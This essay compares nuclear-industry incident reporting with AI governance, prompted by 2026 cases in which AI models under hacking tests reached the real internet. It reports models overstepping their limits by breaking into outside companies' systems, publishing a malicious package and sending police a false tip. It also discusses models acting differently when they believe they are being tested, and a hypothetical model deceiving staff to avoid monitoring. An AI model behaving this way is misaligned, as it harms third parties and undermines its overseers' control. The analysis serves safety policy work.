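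Each developer decided for itself what to do next. OpenAI published within a week. Meta's case came out through the press. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cited unnamed sources who said the model had altered another company's internal systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed its case only after a Wall Street Journal report, about seven weeks after Irregular says it told the developers and about four months after the intrusions.

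Google told the three companies. It also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, which gives no date. Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety measures had worked. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real.

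The 1977 event at Davis-Besse also ended well, but it was still the warning that the operators at Three Mile Island needed. Gemini had already entered the systems of three real companies before it stopped, so Google's competitors could have learned from the case that the test was open to the internet. They might also have wanted to know what in Gemini's training made it stop.

Anthropic's January case went undetected the longest. The company first searched only the runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and missed a set that also had access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling the complete transcripts that METR needed for an independent review. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the case on 10 September, about eight months after it happened.

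### A defective part from a shared supplier

Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, in OpenAI's second case, and in Meta's and Google's. A faulty relay sold to a dozen plants is therefore a good comparison. The earthquake calculations of 1979 are an even better one, because there too the defect was in technical work that one firm had done for several owners.

The defective part is less obvious. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web address, and the test machines could reach the internet when they should not have. But Anthropic says each of its first three cases involved a different scenario, and only one began with a matching name. In two of Google's three cases, Gemini got in with login details it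 had found in public online records.

The common defect was therefore the open connection, and the matching name was only one way it did harm. A warning about fictional company names would have led developers to check the wrong thing. Beaver Valley's owner made a similar mistake in 1978, when it treated its overstressed pipes as a local problem.

Irregular took two days to tell OpenAI, well within the five working days that a reactor supplier has to warn its purchasers. But nuclear defect reports are mostly public, and the NRC got an answer when it asked Stone & Webster in 1979 which other plants had used the faulty program. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular a similar question on 7 August. The company would not say whether it had other affected clients, although it had one, Google.

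Irregular later wrote that it had waited to publish its account until all relevant customers had commented publicly, which is hard to reconcile with Google's silence until 18 September. When the account appeared, The Record noted that it did not give the total number of incidents. A supplier has commercial reasons to let its customers speak first, so it is a poor choice as the only source of a warning that others need.

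Outsiders, meanwhile, had to judge from incomplete evidence whether the failures formed a pattern. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* advised that two cases in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That was a fair reading of the public record, but by then Irregular had traced its fault to more than one developer. If it did inform all the affected developers in late July, it knew of four.

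A developer could not have settled the matter from its own records either. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At that rate, a customer with 1,000 runs would have had at most about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one case, so it could have learned very little from finding none. Irregular was better placed because it could see every customer's runs, provided it could work out which ones had used the faulty set-up. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should insist on this, with a record of the configuration for every test.

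### Was it the test or the model?

If the fault was only in Irregular's set-up, the lesson applied to its customers, but if the models were also at fault, it applied to every developer that trains models in a similar way.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, takes the first view and calls the episode a matter of supplier management. (The article dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's can't all have happened then.) Anthropic took a similar view in July. It had told its models that they had no internet access, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

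In September Anthropic revised this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they had written. Its researchers had re-run parts of the worst incident, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When they edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models' recklessness and their tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

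Two cases that did not involve Irregular also suggest that the problem was wider than one supplier. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI ran the test itself and nobody had left a connection open. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting an unknown vulnerability, a distinction that Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) draws. The other case happened at the British government's AI Security Institute, which had allowed internet access on purpose. Its staff identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's. The institute's monitoring picked up the activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour.

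METR, which also tests models, reviewed its own evaluations and reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). So not every tester that looked for the problem found it.

The cases differed in several ways. OpenAI's agents worked together on Hugging Face, while each of Anthropic's models acted alone. Some models stopped when they recognised a real target, and others kept going. The stops are weaker evidence of safety than they look. One of Anthropic's models stopped by itself, but it usually continued when researchers re-ran the case. Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, but a model that stops only half the time would do the same one time in eight.

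But in every case, a model trained to be persistent in pursuing a goal went outside the test to reach it, and the people running the test had not made sure that it couldn't. Commercial pressure may be another shared cause. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Other testers working to a developer's release date presumably feel the same pressure. On this evidence, an NRC-style screening in late July should have judged the problem generic, even before anyone knew about Google's case.

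### What a bulletin in July could have asked

The NRC sent its 1975 bulletin on cracked pipes two days after the telephone call from Dresden. A regulator that moved as fast after OpenAI's disclosure would have written to every developer on 23 July. It could have asked them to:

- list every hacking test since the start of the year in which the usual safeguards were off, and say who built and ran it
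- check directly whether the test machines could reach the internet, without relying on the design or the contract
- search the records of those tests for activity outside the intended targets, and explain which records the search left out
- describe any alert or outage that staff had put down to a model under test, and what they decided to do about it
- confirm that they had told anyone whose systems a model had entered

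The bulletin would also have had to go to outside testers, who knew things that individual developers did not. It should not have asked for every test to be run offline. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* describes Irregular's argument that models need internet access for their abilities to be fully tested, and the British institute takes a similar view.

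If AI developers had been given the 20 days that reactor owners had in 1975, their answers would have been due on 12 August. A regulator would have had Google's case five weeks before the public did, and OpenAI's account of May and June two weeks before the technical report. Anthropic might have found its January case sooner, because a list of every test by each outside company could have revealed the set that its search missed. The British institute started its test on 25 July, two days after Anthropic stopped its own tests but five days before Anthropic told the public. A warning might have persuaded the institute to set stricter limits before it started.

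The answers to a bulletin would have depended heavily on its wording. In September, after scanning about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic reported no other cases as severe as its four. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a later report of lesser cases, including a false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved killing. A bulletin limited to break-ins would have missed the false tip. The bulletin would also have needed a second deadline, because Anthropic's first answer, given in good faith, was incomplete and partly wrong.

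The closest equivalent to a notice to all developers came in October, after the report on government websites. The Trump administration told AI companies to notify victims and deal with incidents involving their models, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language account of Bloomberg's reporting. Companies can do this only for incidents they have found, and the account mentions no instruction to search for them.

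A bulletin in late July would have come too late for Hugging Face and for the known cases at Irregular. A warning could have prevented some of these incidents only if it had been based on what OpenAI's staff saw in late May, when agents first reached the internet without permission. OpenAI sent one warning before the Hugging Face attack, to the software's maker on 6 July. That was the right way to get the flaw fixed, but it did not tell other developers that models under test were breaking out. If someone had asked every developer in early June whether models were breaking out of their tests, Irregular might have checked its own about eight weeks before Anthropic's call, and Lahav says the fix took less than a day.

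## What AI developers must or may now tell regulators and one another

In July 2026, no regulator was responsible for sending such a bulletin to AI developers. California had a reporting law in force, but it provides for companies to inform the state, not for the state to warn other companies. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on the largest models only on 2 August. Developers have agreed to share some warnings with one another, and since the summer several groups of companies have proposed going further.

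### The two state laws

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025). New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the changes brought it closer to California's law. The final wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

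Both laws apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They place more duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which both laws define in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
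- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control.

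In California, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York gives the developer 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't extend the deadline by waiting to reach a conclusion. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

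The report can be short, but it must give the incident's date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it plainly, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither law requires the developer to explain the cause or say how it will prevent a repeat, both of which a reactor owner must do within 60 days. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

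### Near misses mostly fall outside

Three of the four definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm. No one has reported any injuries from the 2026 break-ins, and the damage was surely far less than $1 billion, so most of them probably did not qualify. The fourth definition might cover OpenAI's agents, which took control of an internal software store without permission. But someone would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

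The nuclear reporting rules also apply to events that do no harm. If they had used California's triggers, they would probably have covered the accident at Three Mile Island, which cost more than $1 billion, but not the earlier event at Davis-Besse.

California's protection for employees who raise concerns is somewhat wider. The protection's definition of an incident includes theft of a model's weights that damages only property, and it covers models below the computing threshold. An employee whose job involves managing these risks may go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must let such employees report anonymously inside the company, tell them each month what it is doing about their reports, and share the reports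 with its directors at least quarterly.

Whistleblowers' tips could matter as much as formal reports. The tip about operators sleeping at Peach Bottom did, but it came from contractors. California's whistleblower protection is for employees, so it may not cover the staff of an outside testing firm.

A company might also discover that a model has crossed a capability threshold without any incident occurring. Both laws require a large developer to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule, though in New York the office must agree to it. When the developer releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Competitors may therefore not learn of a dangerous capability until the model is released, and may never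 learn of it if the company decides not to release the model.

### What the states do with a report

Both offices must review the reports developers send them. California's office may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. New York's office may pass one to other government bodies and must consider sending it to the state's attorney general. Neither law lists other developers among the recipients, and both exempt the reports from public records requests.

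Others get an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due a year later and may also include anything else that state's office considers relevant to the safety of these models. INPO's confidential reports name the plant to other members, but an engineer at another AI company would learn very little from an annual total. Because there are so few frontier developers, the offices may also have to leave out a lot of detail to keep a company anonymous.

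The California legislature justified this secrecy on the grounds that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a method of escaping from a test off the internet, but a much weaker reason to keep it from other developers' security teams, who could check their own tests for the same flaw.

The penalties for not reporting are small. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue above which a developer counts as large. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states' penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller companies with frontier models have the same duty to report incidents.

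New York has one requirement that looks a little like a licence. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and a company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can't refuse or withdraw permission because a model is dangerous, but it will have an up-to-date list of the large developers and a named person at each to whom it can send questions and warnings.

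### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

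The Act does not turn "undue delay" into a number of days for these developers. The EU's code of practice, which a developer can sign as a way of showing that it complies, sets deadlines for a first report. They run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
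- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day category fits the break-ins of 2026 much better than the American laws do, because a cyberattack can qualify without killing anyone or costing $1 billion. It is less clear whether the category covers a model that the developer has not yet put on the European market.

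Under Article 91, the Commission can also require a developer to hand over documents and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission issued binding requests of this kind in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began.

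This is AI's closest equivalent to a section 50.54(f) demand, though it is backed by fines instead of an oath and a threat to the licence. The NRC can also ask about a danger that no existing rule covers, while the Commission asks in order to assess compliance with the Act. But the Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk are broad, so the Commission could probably justify asking every developer subject to them whether its tests were open to the internet.

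Besides questioning a developer, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. So the Commission has rough equivalents of the NRC's demand for sworn answers and its order. The Act does not require the Commission to notify other developers when one reports an incident, or to check whether they share the problem, though the Commission could choose to do both.

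### What developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include most of the leading American developers. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most capable models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, describes how the agreement works. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part so far.

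The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Threats include groups trying to gain access to a model. Capabilities of concern include helping with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and acting autonomously. A company that receives the information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards, its tests or its plans for responding to incidents. The Forum designed the arrangement to protect members' intellectual property and to comply with antitrust law, which can make competitors wary of talking to one another.

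The Forum says information from the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gives no examples, so outsiders have to take its word for this, as they do with INPO.

The agreement's record in 2026 is not encouraging. All four developers whose models broke into outside systems were members. The agreement was more than a year old when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May, and such an escape seems to fit at least one of the three categories. Yet Anthropic started searching its records only after OpenAI had told the public in July. OpenAI may have shared something privately before then, but if so, it did not prompt Anthropic to search.

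The Forum wants to keep this sharing separate from reports to government. It argues that companies will share less with their competitors if what they say could trigger a legal duty to report. It also thinks that voluntary channels suit near misses and early warning signs better than mandatory reports do, because a broad reporting rule would overwhelm the authorities with minor cases.

Both arguments have some force, but plants still let INPO's teams in even though they must tell the NRC about any reportable event a team discovers. It seems a regulator can handle too many reports by hiring people to sort them, but it can't act on a near miss it never hears about.

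The Forum argues more convincingly that full explanations required within days will be unreliable. The NRC deals with this by asking for a quick telephone call first and the cause later, and the industry proposal published three months after the Forum's brief takes a similar approach.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia launched in July, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists the companies that drafted the plan, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, which had been OpenAI's victim three weeks earlier.

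Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. The draft says that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer could not leave out a case because its model had treated the target as simulated. Anthropic first gave roughly that explanation for its three cases.

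The draft sets out a series of deadlines:

1. Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
2. They send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
3. They publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where security, legal and investigative constraints allow.
4. They report on their repairs within 90 days.

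They would also have to keep the evidence, including the instructions the model received and records of the tools it used and the permissions it had. SAFE would analyse the incidents for recurring failures and recommend controls that everyone could adopt. Where appropriate, it could publish tests and detection rules for companies to run on their own systems. These would be more useful than a written description because a company could find out whether it had the problem instead of guessing.

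SAFE is the closest of the channels discussed here to the way lessons spread between reactors. Its triggers would have covered the break-ins of 2026. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, so a SAFE report on Google's case would have been due in early August, about six weeks before Google publicly confirmed the case.

But Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have not joined the alliance. Those are the four companies whose models broke out. The alliance had more than 100 members by then, and when asked about OpenAI's absence, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford pointed to the hundreds of companies waiting for approval. The number of members and applicants is a poor measure of success for such a body. Firms that use AI models can tell one another a good deal about what goes wrong in use, but they can't report what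 happens inside a developer's own training runs and tests.

Another weakness is that a company has no safe harbour if it sends SAFE a damaging report, meaning no promise that the report won't count against it in court or with a regulator. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback". Companies already share information about hackers without much protection, but they are usually describing someone else's misconduct, whereas a report to SAFE would describe misconduct by the company's own model.

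The SAFE draft takes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as its model. That system collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. SAFE could not offer a similar waiver unless a government agreed to it, and the draft admits government agencies only as observers without control.

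SAFE still appears to be a proposal. In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes other work by several alliance members, who helped build a set of tools for finding and reducing risks in AI models, released on 1 December.

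### The plans of September 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not in the alliance. On 15 September OpenAI said the three were working on a standards body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an American organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. His proposed body would test the most powerful models before release, and the industry would pay for most of it.

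Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the biggest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors choosing them. His worry is fair even if their motives are good, because a body that three companies design could easily set requirements that only they can afford.

The more immediate limitation for sharing lessons is that Hassabis described a body that would test models before release, while the 2026 break-ins happened during tests and training. The body might learn a great deal that would help other developers, but the proposal, as reported, does not make it responsible for telling them.

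Similarly, the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September doesn't oblige them to tell anyone else about the problems they find. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which could help a company find its own problems sooner.

### Where the chain breaks

The table arranges the channels that already have terms, at least in draft, by their nearest equivalent in the nuclear system.

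| Channel | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Who reports to whom | First deadline | Who else may learn of it | Must other developers act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Event report to the NRC | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | State and federal government; anonymised totals each year | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Event report to the NRC | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Other government bodies; anonymised totals from 2028 | No |
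| EU AI Act and code of practice | Event report to the NRC | Developers of models with systemic risk to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | National authorities, where appropriate | No |
| Commission information request | Section 50.54(f) demand | The developer that receives it to the Commission | Set in each request | At the Commission's discretion, within confidentiality rules | Only if they receive one too, and then only to answer |
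| Frontier Model Forum | INPO's shared database | Members to one another | None published | Nobody outside the membership so far | No |
| SAFE (draft) | INPO event report | Members to SAFE | Four business days | Affected organisations; the public within 30 days, where appropriate | No, SAFE would only recommend |

State laws in California and New York require the office that receives a report to review it, but not to ask whether other developers might have the same problem, as the NRC's Clearinghouse would, or to tell anyone in the industry the answer.

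Suppose that in February 2027 a developer discovers that its model has been deceiving staff to avoid monitoring, and that the cause is a training method its competitors also use. This would probably meet the fourth definition of a critical safety incident, and the developer would then have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Its competitors might not read about it until the annual reports due on 1 January 2028, almost eleven months later, where it would appear only as part of an anonymised total. They would have no duty to check their own models after reading the reports.

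The developer could warn others sooner by publishing the finding or taking it to the Frontier Model Forum, and nothing in either law seems to stop an official from giving the industry a general warning that does not disclose the report. An outside researcher who found the problem could tell every developer, but only one at a time. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* points out that reporting a flaw to one developer does not help the next one learn of it any faster. All of these warnings depend on someone choosing to make the effort, as the warnings about the stuck valve did in 1978.

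New York could fix part of this without a new law. Its office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including requirements about information after a critical safety incident and about plans for sharing. It could perhaps require a developer to publish the cause of an incident and the fix, which would do much of what an NRC information notice does. But the power concerns information, and probably does not let the office make other developers change anything.

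A lesson from one company could become enforceable at another in one indirect way. Both states require a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, responds to incidents and takes account of the industry's best practices. The developer must follow its framework or face a penalty, which is stricter than the NRC's treatment of a reactor owner's commitment. If a developer promised in its framework to carry out SAFE's recommendations, for example, it could be fined for ignoring one. But the developer chooses what to promise, and it can later change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

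## Does the nuclear arrangement carry over to AI developers?

Several writers think the nuclear industry shows how AI developers could all act on what one of them finds. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues this in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He divides regulation into two jobs. The first is learning about new risks and showing companies how to avoid the worst of them, which he thinks INPO has done well for nearly five decades. The second is imposing binding rules and punishing companies that break them. He wants the big American AI developers to set up their own body to do the first job.

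Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They make five recommendations for industry bodies and two for national regulators. They conclude that voluntary bodies can play an important part in reducing AI risks, because AI companies have the expertise and the money. This is a modest claim, since a voluntary body could be well worth having even if it could never make anyone pause.

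Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. She found that the comparison can help even where the two fields differ. It supplies concepts, warns of approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But she accepts that copying a nuclear policy directly requires a much closer similarity than these uses do. The argument for copying the NRC and INPO depends on six premises:

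1. Rivals' models are alike enough that a finding about one matters to all.
2. An accident at one developer would harm the others.
3. Developers can share what they find without losing ground to one another.
4. A regulator holds a licence that it can suspend.
5. Someone can inspect whether a developer has complied.
6. Notice and action can come fast enough for the pace of AI.

A body that only shares lessons could manage without the fourth, but a duty to pause needs something close to all six.

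### Are the models alike enough?

James Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists "essentially identical technology" among the nuclear industry's advantages in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), a talk on why INPO works and why other industries can't replicate it. That exaggerates how similar the plants are. The NRC dealt with their differences by asking which plants had the faulty part or had used the faulty program.

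A regulator could ask AI developers the same sort of question about a badly configured test. A dangerous capability is harder to trace, because developers keep their training methods secret and a rival's model may be better at programming but worse at hacking. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that general-purpose systems have fuzzy boundaries and arbitrary thresholds, which makes it hard to agree on standard categories. Two companies that both report a "critical" model may mean different things.

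But a regulator can ask about other models before it knows whether they have the capability. One developer's result shows that the capability is within reach, and that is reason enough for companies with similar computing power to check their own models for it. In 1979 the NRC found the faulty earthquake method at 20 more reactors, but mostly in only a few systems. The premise is therefore strong enough to justify a warning and a set of questions, but not to justify stopping every developer's training runs before they answer.

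### Would an accident at one harm the rest?

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj applies Rees's argument about shared risk to AI companies and suggests that they could regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

However, Bhardwaj also describes a different kind of dependence. If one developer pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow, and if it releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, they may take that as permission. Utilities had a reason to inspect each other because they feared each other's accidents, but a developer that fears a competitor's progress has a reason to hurry. Mengesha points out that Anthropic had allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Under a rule like that, one company's dangerous finding could lead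 another to loosen its precautions.

Nuclear owners also had a financial tie that AI developers lack. Devanney argues that after Three Mile Island the owners realised they were in effect one another's insurers, because the Price-Anderson Act makes all of them pay towards a very large accident. He calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the rapid creation of INPO. Congress could create a similar tie between AI developers. One proposal in Hatz's review would use nuclear liability law as a model, making the operator responsible, limiting its liability, and providing for compulsory insurance or a government indemnity. To make rivals care about one another's safety, the law would also need a common fund, so that all developers pay towards a very large accident caused by any one of them.

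The events of 2026 have so far given the companies little reason to fear for the whole industry. Victor doubts that any of the escapes was serious enough to prompt real self-regulation. Clubic's French news report *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially that summer to sell shares to the public, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. But the 1977 event at Davis-Besse did not alarm the nuclear industry either. The premise may be true and still not lead anyone to act until after a disaster.

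### Can rivals share without losing ground?

Ellis thought nuclear companies had two other advantages. Utilities mostly served their own regions, so they competed less, and they had no trade secrets to protect. Neither is true of AI developers. Victor expects few of them would lend key employees to a review body, as utilities do, or risk losing intellectual property. He would instead staff the body with engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well enough to stay.

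Competition is a bigger obstacle to pausing than to sharing warnings. Suppose five developers consider pausing for a month. If one carries on while the other four pause, it gains $2 billion of business, mostly from them. It also adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the industry $100 billion, or $20 billion per developer. Its own expected loss is $200 million, so it still gains $1.8 billion on balance. The industry gains almost nothing and takes on an expected loss of $1 billion. A utility in 1980 had much less to gain from a rival's shutdown, because it could not simply take over the rival's customers.

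Regional monopolies may matter less than Ellis suggests, though. Utilities later sold about half the country's reactors to companies that had to compete, and INPO survived. But those companies already belonged to a working system or bought plants that did, and staying in or joining such a system is easier than persuading rivals to start one. The new reactor companies, which do have designs to protect, are negotiating non-disclosure agreements with INPO.

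A report of a dangerous AI capability can also teach rivals how to draw it out of their own models. A reactor owner wants to get rid of a cracked pipe, but a developer may want its model to be good at finding software flaws, since customers will pay for that. Testers sometimes need particular instructions, tools or running times to bring out an ability, and a rival could use the same method to improve its product. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement restricts members to safety uses of what they learn, but those uses include designing evaluations and making training data to fix known safety gaps. Staff who learn a technique for one purpose can't easily forget it when they work on another. A notice should therefore describe what the model can do and why earlier tests missed it, and the method should go in confidence only to the people who run the tests.

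### Is there a licence to suspend?

No American developer needs a licence to train a model. New York will require a statement from developers starting in 2027, but that statement is not a licence. The NRC has the power to stop a reactor because it licenses reactors, and at Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism had little effect until the NRC used that power.

Building a comparable system could take a long time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that countries developed nuclear regulation gradually over seventy years, and that governments are unlikely to adopt strong controls on AI all at once. Victor argues that industries regulate themselves partly because they expect the government to step in if they don't, and he thinks the American government may no longer be able to do so credibly.

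A government can still put pressure on a developer without licensing it. Mengesha suggests linking the quality of a company's emergency plans to government contracts, access to public computing power and lighter regulation. The company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own stated trigger was met. These incentives might work well for planning, but the bond would have to be very large to stop a company that expects to gain billions by carrying on.

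Existing law has stopped access to a model at least once. *Kicking down the AI ladder*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, says that Anthropic abruptly disabled its Fable 5 model for users outside the United States after an American export-control directive, and calls this "an effective veto". The veto covered only foreign access, and export controls are a poor tool for stopping an American company from training a model at home.

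### Could anyone inspect a pause?

Judging whether a model is safe is much harder than seeing whether a reactor is running, and experts disagree about how to do it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that rapid change makes an audit before release "a moving target", and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. Models may also behave differently when they take a situation for a test, which was part of Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins.

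Checking that a developer has stopped a training run is simpler. Hatz describes researchers who would monitor chips instead of software, because chips are physical objects and few companies supply them. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so it is difficult to hide from someone with access to the data centre's records. The inspector would still have to distinguish training from the work the same chips do for customers. Checking that staff had stopped using a finished model internally would be harder still, because that needs far fewer chips.

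In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that organisations such as METR would get continuing access to internal systems, training and safety practices, much as employees do. Victor likes the idea but thinks it lacks the necessary independence. Evaluators on site may still be worth having, since the tip to the NRC about Peach Bottom came from contractors who worked alongside the sleeping operators. Those contractors had raised the problem with the company's managers without result, so an embedded evaluator would need the right to go straight to a regulator.

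### Is there time?

The NRC's quickest responses were the 1975 bulletin, which took two days, and the March 1979 orders, which took five. But the first shutdown orders after Three Mile Island took forty days, and the bulletin about Byron took almost six months.

Even the fastest of these would have been too slow to stop OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which escaped the day after the company resumed its hacking tests. Only the developer can stop an escape in progress. A notice protects the companies where the same thing has not happened yet, and a few days may be soon enough for them.

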